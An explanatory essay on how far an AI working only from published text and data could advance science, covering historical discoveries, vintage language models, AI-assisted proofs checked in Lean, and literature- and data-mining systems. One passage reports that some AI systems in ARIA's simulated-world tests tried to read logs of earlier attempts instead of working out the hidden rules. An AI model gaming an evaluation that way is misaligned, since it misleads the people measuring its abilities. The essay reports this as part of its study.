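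The positron is a similar success for theory, though it began with a mistake. In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that also allowed states of negative energy. In 1930 he suggested that gaps among these states were protons, which required no new particle. Other theorists showed that the gaps must have the same mass as the electron, while a proton is about 1,800 times heavier. In 1931 Dirac therefore predicted a new particle, a positive electron. Carl Anderson photographed its track in a cloud chamber the following year while studying cosmic rays, though he wasn't looking for Dirac's particle. Theorists had corrected the mistake with mathematics alone, but if no such particle had appeared, physicists might well have blamed the equation.

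### What nobody could have read

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, when a coated screen in his darkened laboratory glowed although he had covered his electrical discharge tube with black cardboard. A good reader of the physics of the time might have guessed that light could exist at much shorter wavelengths than ultraviolet, but could not have learned from any publication that tubes in ordinary laboratories were already giving it off, or that it would pass through flesh and stop at bone. Two men in Philadelphia had made an X-ray photograph by accident in 1890, but they didn't know what it was and put it away.

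The discovery of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, is also usually described as an accident, but anyone who had combined two earlier papers would have had good reason to build a receiver to look for it. In 1941 Andrew McKellar published evidence that molecules between the stars were at about 2.3 degrees above absolute zero. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that radiation from a hot early universe should now be at about 5 degrees. The two papers together weren't proof, because collisions with other particles could also warm a molecule, and only a measurement could show that the radiation came from everywhere. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson made that measurement by accident in 1964, when their radio antenna in New Jersey picked up a hiss they couldn't get rid of, equally strong from every direction.

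High-temperature superconductors would have been harder to discover by reading alone. Before 1986, the highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct was 23 degrees above absolute zero, in a metal alloy, and many physicists thought anything much higher was theoretically impossible. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM in Zurich, then found superconductivity at around 30 degrees in a ceramic of lanthanum, barium and copper oxide. They had become interested in the compound through a paper by French chemists, who reported that it conducted like a metal but measured it only down to about minus 100 degrees Celsius. The superconductivity appeared some 140 degrees below that. An AI could have put the ceramic on a list of compounds to test, but it could hardly have been confident that it would superconduct, since physicists still haven't agreed on a theory of why these materials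 do.

### Why the famous cases mislead

These stories are famous because the theories turned out to be true. To estimate how often reasoning from the literature succeeds, we would also need to count the equally elegant theories that failed, and few people write books about those. Einstein, for example, spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unify gravity with electromagnetism. He was guided by much the same taste for mathematical simplicity as in his earlier work, but he never found a theory that worked.

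In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that unified the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces and implied that protons should occasionally decay. In the early 1980s physicists filled a tank in an Ohio salt mine with thousands of tonnes of water to look for these decays. They saw none, which ruled out the simplest version of the theory. A system that was given everything written by 1980 and favoured the most elegant theory would probably have chosen this one.

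The sample is also biased towards accidents, because an accidental discovery, such as a screen that glows unexpectedly, makes a good story. Most measurements are planned and dull, such as the melting point of an alloy or the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, and people rarely tell stories about them. Nearly all the well-known examples also come from physics, where a short equation can cover many facts, so they are weak evidence of how far reading would get an AI in biology.

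### Hassabis's test

An experiment could replace some of this guesswork. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed giving a machine all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that he expects an AI to pass this test within the next decade.

Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a library that runs to 1911 already contains the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model couldn't come up with. The model would still have to find the equations, which took Einstein until 1915 and a great deal of help from Grossmann. A cutoff at the end of 1906 would also test whether the model could come up with the equivalence principle.

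Researchers have begun to build the models the test requires, called vintage language models, which are trained only on text written before a chosen date. Michael Hla has released some under the username mhla, including one with a cutoff of 1900. mhla's *GPT-1905* describes a sister model trained on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which cover Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, the largest vintage model with published test scores, on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026).

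Luo and colleagues compared the models by asking them about historical events from before each model's cutoff. An answer counted as correct if it gave the right year and some further accurate information. They also used multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, on which guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens of text | Cutoff | Events recalled | Easy science questions |
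|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | about 22 billion | 1900 | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | 34.5% | 55.8% |

A modern model with only 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) answered 77.4 per cent of the same science questions correctly. Some of the gap is due to old-fashioned language and to questions about later discoveries. But even talkie gets more than four in ten easy school questions wrong. A model that weak is not a serious candidate for discovering general relativity, and its failure would be almost no evidence about what a more capable model could do.

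Levine and colleagues repeat Hassabis's question but report no attempt to answer it, and they couldn't use talkie for that test anyway because its library already contains general relativity. They suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent. In their closest attempt at a discovery test so far, they showed their vintage models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved a few. Every correct solution was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best one, talkie turned a program that encodes messages into one that decodes them by changing a plus sign to a minus.

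The model's forecasts are not impressive either. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* quotes its prediction that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days in 2026, although a German liner had already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929.

### Leaks, size and hints

Success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge gets into old text. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface added in 1960. Talkie's builders filtered its training text for anachronisms, but the model still picked up some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Hla writes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that he trained a stricter version of his 1900 model because the standard one includes some later data.

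Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to the way libraries catalogue periodicals. A library may date every volume by the year the periodical started, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter, and the model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In their tests, no model gave even loosely correct answers about more than 0.9 per cent of events after its cutoff. That rate is low, but the same dating error could affect scientific journals. *Nature* started in 1869, so a volume from the 1920s could pass the filter and give the model a full explanation of Einstein's theory.

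Modern knowledge can also enter a model when it is trained to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers during training, and they accept that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers written freely by modern models. Hla's stricter version learns from rewards in a final stage he calls "discovery RL". If those rewards come from a judge that draws on modern physics, they can steer the model towards the right answer even if no modern pages leaked into the text it was trained on.

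Bigger models would be more capable, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. An earlier cutoff would leave less text. The text they have is also of poor quality. A model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old pages learns only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raises that to 70 per cent.

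The existing libraries also have the wrong contents for relativity. They are almost entirely in English, while Einstein published in German. TypewriterLM's library has only one dedicated collection of scientific papers, from the Royal Society, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the text.

The wording of the question can give the answer away too. Suppose the tester describes a man in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration, and asks what follows for a beam of light. That question contains the equivalence principle, so the model only has to take the last step. The model would find it much harder to say what is wrong with the accepted theory of gravity. Testers can also help the model by choosing among its answers. If it writes 1,000 theories and a modern physicist picks out the right one, the physicist has contributed up to ten bits of information that nobody had in 1911. Choosing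 among answers does no harm in the Python test, because a computer can run each program and see whether it works, but the equivalent check for general relativity required observing an eclipse.

### What a fair test would need

Telling a strong modern model to forget everything after 1911 is an easy but unreliable shortcut, because such instructions may leave later knowledge in place (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). It is also unclear whether a modern model can imitate the period well. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answer, but commercial models did better at writing their own answers, and no model was fully convincing.

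Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested testing a strong model on a discovery too recent for it to have read about. That solves the problem of size and most of the problem of leaks. But the tester would have to wait for a suitable discovery, and discoveries like relativity are rare.

Tests on invented worlds don't require waiting. ARIA, a British research agency, tests AI systems on simulated worlds whose rules are hidden (*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes*, 2026). In a post two days later, ARIA (2026) reported that in early runs some systems tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of working out the rules, so information about even an invented world can leak. The systems also explore their worlds through software tools, which amounts to having a laboratory. A test of an internet-only AI would have to give it a fixed set of old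 observations and no way to make more.

A historical test would still be worth running if it covered several discoveries, used neutral questions, limited the number of answers and hid from the graders which answers came from the machine. It should also include questions that the existing writing can't settle. For example, testers could give one model everything written up to 1845 and ask about Uranus's orbit, and give another everything up to 1906 and ask about Mercury's. A model that confidently predicted a new planet in both cases would be right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury, as Le Verrier was. A better answer would include other possible explanations for each orbit and where astronomers should look to test them.

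## Which sciences can advance without a laboratory?

An internet-only AI can complete the whole research cycle in pure mathematics and much of algorithm design, which is the search for better computing procedures. In these fields the problem, the proposed answer and the check all fit inside a computer. A mathematician can check a proof by computer, and a programmer can test a program by running it. The AI can't do the tests that chemistry requires. Le Verrier also couldn't tell from his calculations that he was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan, because somebody had to look through a telescope. DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that AI is changing mathematics and algorithm design first because no physical experiment interrupts the work.

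### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error, found a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications for two four-by-four matrices, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method for two-by-two matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a four-by-four matrix as a two-by-two grid of two-by-two blocks lets his method be used twice, which reduces the total to 7 × 7, or 49. According to DeBardeleben, AlphaEvolve's method for complex numbers takes 48, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

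Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the general method. A person writes the problem as code and supplies a program that scores answers. Language models then write many candidate programs, and the scoring program runs each one. AlphaEvolve keeps the highest-scoring candidates, the language models write variations on those, and the cycle repeats without human supervision.

A computer can check exactly whether a procedure for multiplying matrices is correct. The procedure is a list of formulas, and the computer can multiply them out with letters in place of numbers to see whether they give the right 16 entries for every possible pair of matrices. The language models can therefore be wrong nearly all the time without doing harm, because the check rejects their mistakes.

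Saving one multiplication in 49 compounds when a program uses the procedure at several levels, which is possible because the entries of a matrix can themselves be blocks of numbers. At five levels, which covers matrices with 1,024 rows, the program does nearly 10 per cent fewer multiplications. That doesn't guarantee a faster program, because additions and moving data also take time.

A search like this is limited by the quality of its scoring. If the scoring program tests each sorting procedure on only ten lists, the search may produce one that sorts those ten lists and no others.

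The degree–diameter problem is another case where checking is easy. For example, if no airport in an airline network has more than three routes, and passengers can get from any airport to any other with at most one change, the network can have at most ten airports. For most larger limits nobody knows the maximum, so mathematicians keep a public table of the largest networks found so far for 126 combinations of limits. A computer can check a new entry by counting the routes from each airport and tracing the shortest journeys.

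DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in the table's log between the start of 2026 and 7 October, in 80 of the 126 cells. That is more than two per cell on average, so many of them replaced records set earlier the same year. The log for earlier years is incomplete, so the size of the increase is uncertain, and the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. A record shows only that a network of that size exists, and it would take a proof to show that no larger one does.

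### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language with symbols, and other mathematicians check them by reading. According to the *FrontierMath* page on open problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation, this checking is labour-intensive and error-prone even for people, and AI graders aren't yet reliable enough for advanced work. Epoch AI therefore picks unsolved problems whose answers a program can check.

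Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, makes many more problems checkable. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013, according to the computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

The author first types this statement in Lean's language, then writes a proof that rewrites the expression as (x − 1)²(x + 1). The first factor can't be negative because it is a square, and the second can't be negative because x is at least −1, so their product can't be negative. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step against the rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. People who audit a Lean proof also look for extra axioms (assumptions added without proof) and for the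 keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap.

Bastounis and colleagues then gave the chatbot GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of the same theorem and asked for a Lean version. The proof used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², whose product is −1 when x is 0. The chatbot found the right factors and returned a valid Lean proof. Lean's check of the new proof was sound, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a check of the original argument.

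Somebody also has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. If the author types "x is at least 5" by mistake, Lean will accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem.

Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow enough to limit this work. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a theorem he thought might be his most important, as Quanta Magazine (2021) reported. Volunteers took about half a year to check the part he was least sure of.

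### What AI proved in 2026

In February 2026 mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research problems whose solutions they had kept unpublished so that no model could have read them. Google DeepMind reports that its system Aletheia solved six within the week allowed, the best result. Aletheia pairs a model that writes proofs with a second that checks them in ordinary language and sends back any flaws it finds. Ten problems is a small sample, so a system that solves anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths of such problems could plausibly have got the same score. OpenAI also attempted all ten, and in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) it acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

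On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute set million-dollar prizes in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI's answer is no, because the speed can become infinite in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, running code and consulting stored online information, which is very close to an AI that has only a fixed copy of the internet.

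The agents took 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17, but the agents had a hint. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it began after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related equations for almost a year. They alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied. Even a rumour alone helps a solver, by suggesting that the problem is within reach.

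The theorem is better established than the written proof in the paper OpenAI published with it. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two don't match. For instance, one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. They accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but make no claim about whether the written proof is. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

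OpenAI's solution allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result that needs no such force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported shortly afterwards that nobody outside their team had checked it.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 open problems. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent. That is only a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the list of failures. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish that list.

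About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the batch to turn out correct or fixable, and worries mainly about the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. It revised 14 more (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own area, number theory. He thought seven of them were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

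The most famous result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also has the best independent confirmation. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November Alpöge released a Lean proof, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he doesn't yet fully understand. The proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines.

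Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo recompiled every file and found no errors or extra axioms. His page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), also records a successful run of nanoda, a checker written independently of Lean's own. Sutherland got the same result at MIT. The groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Checking the statement was easier because the proof used a definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib.

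The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require a proof to be published, at least two years to pass, and mathematicians to generally accept it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). But the computer checks of the proof are already much stronger evidence that the hypothesis is true than a referee's approval is for the result of an ordinary paper.

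### Reading takes longer than proving

The slowest step in mathematics is now people reading the proofs. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, calls the coming problem "proof indigestion". About 216 of the main results in OpenAI's October batch have no Lean proof, if those results correspond to the batch's 372 families. If an expert needed a month to check each one, checking them all would take one person 18 years. The model spent the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking on each result.

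A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about whether a result is true, but people may still have little idea why it is true. Rubinstein's written guide to the Riemann proof had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses stated without proof. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the Riemann hypothesis was true (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, 2026).

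Whether people need to understand an AI's proof depends on what they want the result for. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. If an AI proved the hypothesis, anyone could drop that assumption without reading the proof. A mathematician who wanted to use the proof's methods on another problem would have to understand them first. Another AI might not need to wait for that mathematician, since it can build on a Lean proof that no human has read.

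AI can speed up the reading too. DeBardeleben raises this objection to his own argument that checking will become the bottleneck, since checking is partly reasoning. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the 17 million lines as about 76,000. Six checking programs accepted the short version in a five-hour run. But 76,000 lines is still a lot for a person to understand, and software can't determine which of 372 families of results deserve attention.

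### Experiments that run on computers

Machine-learning research, unlike mathematics, depends on experiments. Nobody can prove in advance that a new way of training a language model will beat the old one. To find out, a researcher trains two models that are alike except for the method, gives both the same tests and compares the scores. Random variation can make the worse method look better, so a careful researcher repeats the comparison several times.

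All of that happens on computers, so an internet-only AI can do it if it has enough of them. The Japanese company Sakana AI has built the AI Scientist, a system that turns an idea into a draft paper by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human working day. DeBardeleben points out that these figures are preliminary, and that more activity doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

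An experiment on a small AI model may take minutes, but what works there may fail on the largest models, which can take months to train. Forecasters disagree about how much the supply of computing power will slow AI research. Some questions also require studying people. Test scores can show that a tutoring program answers algebra questions correctly, but researchers have to try it with pupils to find out whether they learn more.

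### Where each field does its checking

Mathematicians work without laboratories, so an AI that only has the internet is not at a disadvantage in mathematics for lacking one. AI's successes in mathematics are good evidence of how well it can reason, but weak evidence of how far reasoning alone would get in a field that depends on measurement. Chemists and biologists do much of their checking in a wet lab, a laboratory where people or robots handle physical samples such as cells and chemicals. The times below are rough, and exceptions are easy to find.

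| Field | What decides a claim | Where the check happens | Rough time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A valid proof of the right statement | A computer, if the proof is in Lean; otherwise human readers | Minutes to hours by computer; months to years by readers |
| Algorithm design | A proof or exact test of correctness, and a measure of cost | A computer | Seconds to days |
| Machine-learning research | How well a trained model does on tests | Computers, sometimes thousands of chips | Minutes to months |
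| Theoretical physics | Proof, for consistency; measurement, for truth about nature | A computer or human readers, then an observatory or particle accelerator | Hours to years for the proof; years to decades for the measurement |
| Chemistry | Making the substance and measuring it | A wet lab | Days to months |
| Biology | Effects in cells, animals or wild populations | A wet lab, an animal house or the field | Days to years |
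| Medicine | What happens to patients | Hospitals and clinics | Months to many years |

Theories in physics are checked for consistency and against measurements, because a consistent theory can still fail to describe the world. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four known forces, is free of contradictions and holds without simplifying approximations. A committee of five outside physicists checked that the proof's roughly one million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and accepted the proof on 10 November. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten calls the proof a very important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match measurements extremely well.

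A proof that a theory of quantum gravity is consistent would give physicists sound mathematics but no measurement to test the theory against. Getting such a measurement can take decades. Peter Higgs and others proposed the particle that bears his name in 1964, and physicists at CERN found it in 2012, after they had built an accelerator 27 kilometres in circumference.

AlphaEvolve can also search for catalysts, substances that speed up a chemical reaction, but it has to score them with an approximate calculation. Suppose it considers a million candidates, of which 100 really work, and the calculation is right about 99 per cent of them. It will pass 99 of the good catalysts and about 10,000 bad ones, so roughly one in a hundred of the candidates it passes will work. That is a big improvement on one in 10,000, but an exact check would have passed only the good ones. Google DeepMind therefore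 treats AlphaEvolve's best materials as leads for chemists to test.

In biology, many tests must wait for cells or animals to grow. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, and a mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so a study of effects on a mouse's grandchildren takes months at best. Robots can run more of these studies at once, but they can't make the mice mature faster.

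How long it takes to test a medical treatment depends mostly on the claim being tested. Doctors can see within minutes whether an anaesthetic works, but they have to follow patients for five years to find out whether a drug helps more of them survive that long. Measures such as tumour size can give an earlier indication, but a drug that shrinks tumours doesn't always make people live longer.

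## How many discoveries lie unnoticed in published papers and data?

Experiments in biology and medicine are slow, so an internet-only AI would do best there if people had already run the right experiments but nobody had combined the results. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found two such cases by searching medical databases and reading the papers, and published them between 1986 and 1988. Researchers now call this literature-based discovery, finding a new, testable link by combining published results.

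Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which fingers and toes turn white and numb in the cold because their small arteries close. Papers on the disease reported that patients' blood is often thicker than normal, that their platelets (the cell fragments that start a clot) clump too easily, and that their blood vessels constrict too readily. Separate papers on diet reported that fish oil reduces all three. Swanson found no paper that connected fish oil with Raynaud's, and the two groups of papers hardly cited each other. He proposed that fish oil might help people with the disease.

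In general terms, one literature links A (fish oil) to B (blood thickness), another links B to C (Raynaud's), and nobody has linked A to C. A searcher who starts from the disease collects the Bs from papers about it, looks up what else affects each B, removes anything already linked to the disease, and reads the papers on what is left. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that such links stay invisible because no human can read and combine all the relevant papers. An AI that had read everything wouldn't have that problem.

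*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) describes a small trial that gave the fish-oil idea some support. The 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. Among those with no underlying illness, cold no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. If fish oil did nothing, a result at least that favourable would still occur about one time in eight. The average time before an attack also rose in the fish-oil group, from 31 minutes to about 46. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease didn't improve. Fish oil has not become a standard treatment.

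In 1988 Swanson listed eleven links between magnesium and migraine. For example, magnesium helps to prevent spasms in blood vessels and damps down a wave of electrical disturbance that spreads across the brain in some migraines. The literatures on magnesium and migraine weren't completely separate, because the physiologist Burton Altura had suggested in 1985 that magnesium might work against migraine. Two German trials published in 1996 had conflicting results. In one, with 81 patients, attacks fell by 42 per cent on magnesium and 16 per cent on a placebo. In the other, with 69 patients, about 29 per cent of each group improved enough to count as a success. The American Academy of Neurology rated magnesium "probably effective" in 2012.

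### Why most of the links are false

Swanson read the papers and used his judgement to throw out bad candidates. A program following the same steps without that judgement returns an enormous list. Suppose medical papers cover 20,000 concepts, and each has published links to 200 of the others, scattered at random. Any two concepts then share two intermediates on average (200 × 200 ÷ 20,000), and about 86 per cent of pairs with no published link share at least one. A search starting from Raynaud's would return some 17,000 candidates. If 20 of those really helped patients, researchers testing candidates at random would have to try about 850 for each success. Real papers cluster by topic, so these figures are only illustrative, but an intermediate as common as "inflammation" does connect almost any drug with almost any disease.

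Older programs mostly counted which words appeared together, so they couldn't distinguish a substance that thins the blood from one that thickens it and would make Raynaud's worse. A language model can read the sentence and tell which effect the substance has. But some of the papers will be wrong. Even when they're right, the combined effect may be too small to matter, or B may be a consequence of the disease instead of a cause, so changing it wouldn't help the patient.

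Scoring these programs is difficult too. One common test is whether a program rediscovers Swanson's own links, but there are so few that a developer can easily tune a program to pass. Another is to run the program on papers published before some date and count how many of its proposed links appear in later papers. This test counts a link as true if people went on to write about it and false if nobody has looked, so it rewards a program for predicting what scientists will find interesting.

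The mix of true and false links in the test also matters. Suppose a program accepts 90 per cent of true links and 5 per cent of false ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, about 95 per cent of the links it accepts are true. If only one link in 1,000 is true, which may be closer to real use, under 2 per cent of those it accepts are true.

Newer systems generalise Swanson's approach. *MOOSE-Copilot* (2026) describes a program that starts from the background to a research question and repeatedly searches the literature for an "inspiration" to add. Each search returns several, so the hypotheses branch into a tree. With five inspirations at each of three steps, one question gives 125 hypotheses. The design is based on the assumption that most hypotheses combine a background with published inspirations. Even if that is right, we still don't know how many of the 125 are true.

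### Ideas that reached a laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist has the best-known recent success. It is a group of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them, rank them through a tournament of debates and rework the winners. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how the same stretches of DNA had reached so many species of bacteria. His group had spent most of a decade on the question and had an answer they had not yet published. The DNA spreads between bacteria inside a virus-like shell, which needs a tail to get into a cell, and tails usually fit only certain bacteria.

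His group had found that the shells pick up tails from many different viruses, which lets them enter many kinds of bacteria. Within two days, Co-Scientist ranked that explanation first among its suggestions.

Sceptics objected that the group had already published much of the answer, and they were largely right. The title of the group's 2023 paper in *Cell Host & Microbe* states that this family of DNA elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", and Co-Scientist had that paper. At the time, the researchers thought the shells took tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. The missing step was that the shells could also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés told *New Scientist* that everything had been published, but in different bits.

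Those bits included results from the group's own experiments, so comparing two days with a decade is misleading. During that decade, the group produced much of the evidence that Co-Scientist read, and then proved that Co-Scientist's top-ranked explanation was true. Penadés also chose a question that he knew had an interesting answer. The case is still good evidence that published papers can imply a correct idea that experts have been slow to see, since the people who wrote the 2023 paper hadn't seen it at the time.

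Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that chronic liver disease causes. He tested three of its suggestions and two of his own on tiny clumps of human liver tissue grown from stem cells. Two of Co-Scientist's three reduced the scarring, and neither of his did. With only five drugs, this is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If the same five drugs had been divided between them at random, both effective ones would have been among Co-Scientist's three 30 per cent of the time. New Scientist quoted Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, as saying that scientists already knew the drugs acted against fibrosis. Co-Scientist may therefore have found good candidates that other people had already noticed.

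DeBardeleben points out that experts chose which of Co-Scientist's biomedical proposals to test in the laboratory. The results therefore depend on the experts' choices as well as the system, and they don't give a success rate for everything the system proposed.

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, depended on experiments more directly. It looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss in older people (Ghareeb et al., 2025, *Robin*). A layer of cells behind the retina normally clears away debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed making that layer clear more of it and listed drugs that might do so. People tested ten of them on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the measurements. One drug, which blocks the enzyme ROCK, worked well, so Robin suggested others for another round. The best was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors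 already prescribed for glaucoma.

According to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, though other researchers had linked ROCK to macular degeneration by 2015. Robin selected ripasudil after seeing the results of the first round. An internet-only AI would have had to put it on the original list, among all the drugs that looked equally promising before testing. Ripasudil still needs trials in patients, since clearing more debris in a dish may not save sight.

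### Searching data instead of papers

Public databases probably hold more undiscovered facts than papers do, because researchers usually collect data for one purpose and never examine most of it for anything else. In *Petabase-scale sequence alignment catalyses viral discovery*, for example, Edgar and colleagues (2022) searched 5.7 million public sets of genetic sequences for a gene that RNA viruses need to copy themselves. They found more than 100,000 new viruses, about ten times the number previously described. The samples had come from animals, soil, water and much else, and most of the scientists who collected them weren't looking for viruses. The search required no new samples, but a gene sequence alone rarely shows what a virus does to its host.

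That search looked for one known gene, whereas Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad research question and chooses what to analyse. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that a typical run reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code in up to 12 hours. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79.4 per cent accurate. They judged accurate about 86 per cent of the statements about data analysis, 82 per cent of those about the literature, and only 58 per cent of those that combined evidence into an interpretation.

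Unfortunately, discoveries depend most on that last kind of statement. If a conclusion rests on three interpretations, each with an independent 58 per cent chance of being right, all three will be right about one time in five. The 58 per cent comes from a small number of statements, and newer models may do better. Mitchener and colleagues also describe seven findings by Kosmos. Three matched results that researchers had already reached but Kosmos hadn't looked up, which suggests that it can find real patterns. However, its collaborators chose the datasets and questions, which is a large part of finding something nobody has noticed.

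Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that Claude had done more of that work itself. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a find among reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours. They narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. In a virus that infects bacteria, one agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes. The row resembled part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but Anthropic considered the repeats and a neighbouring protein new. It named the system ART.

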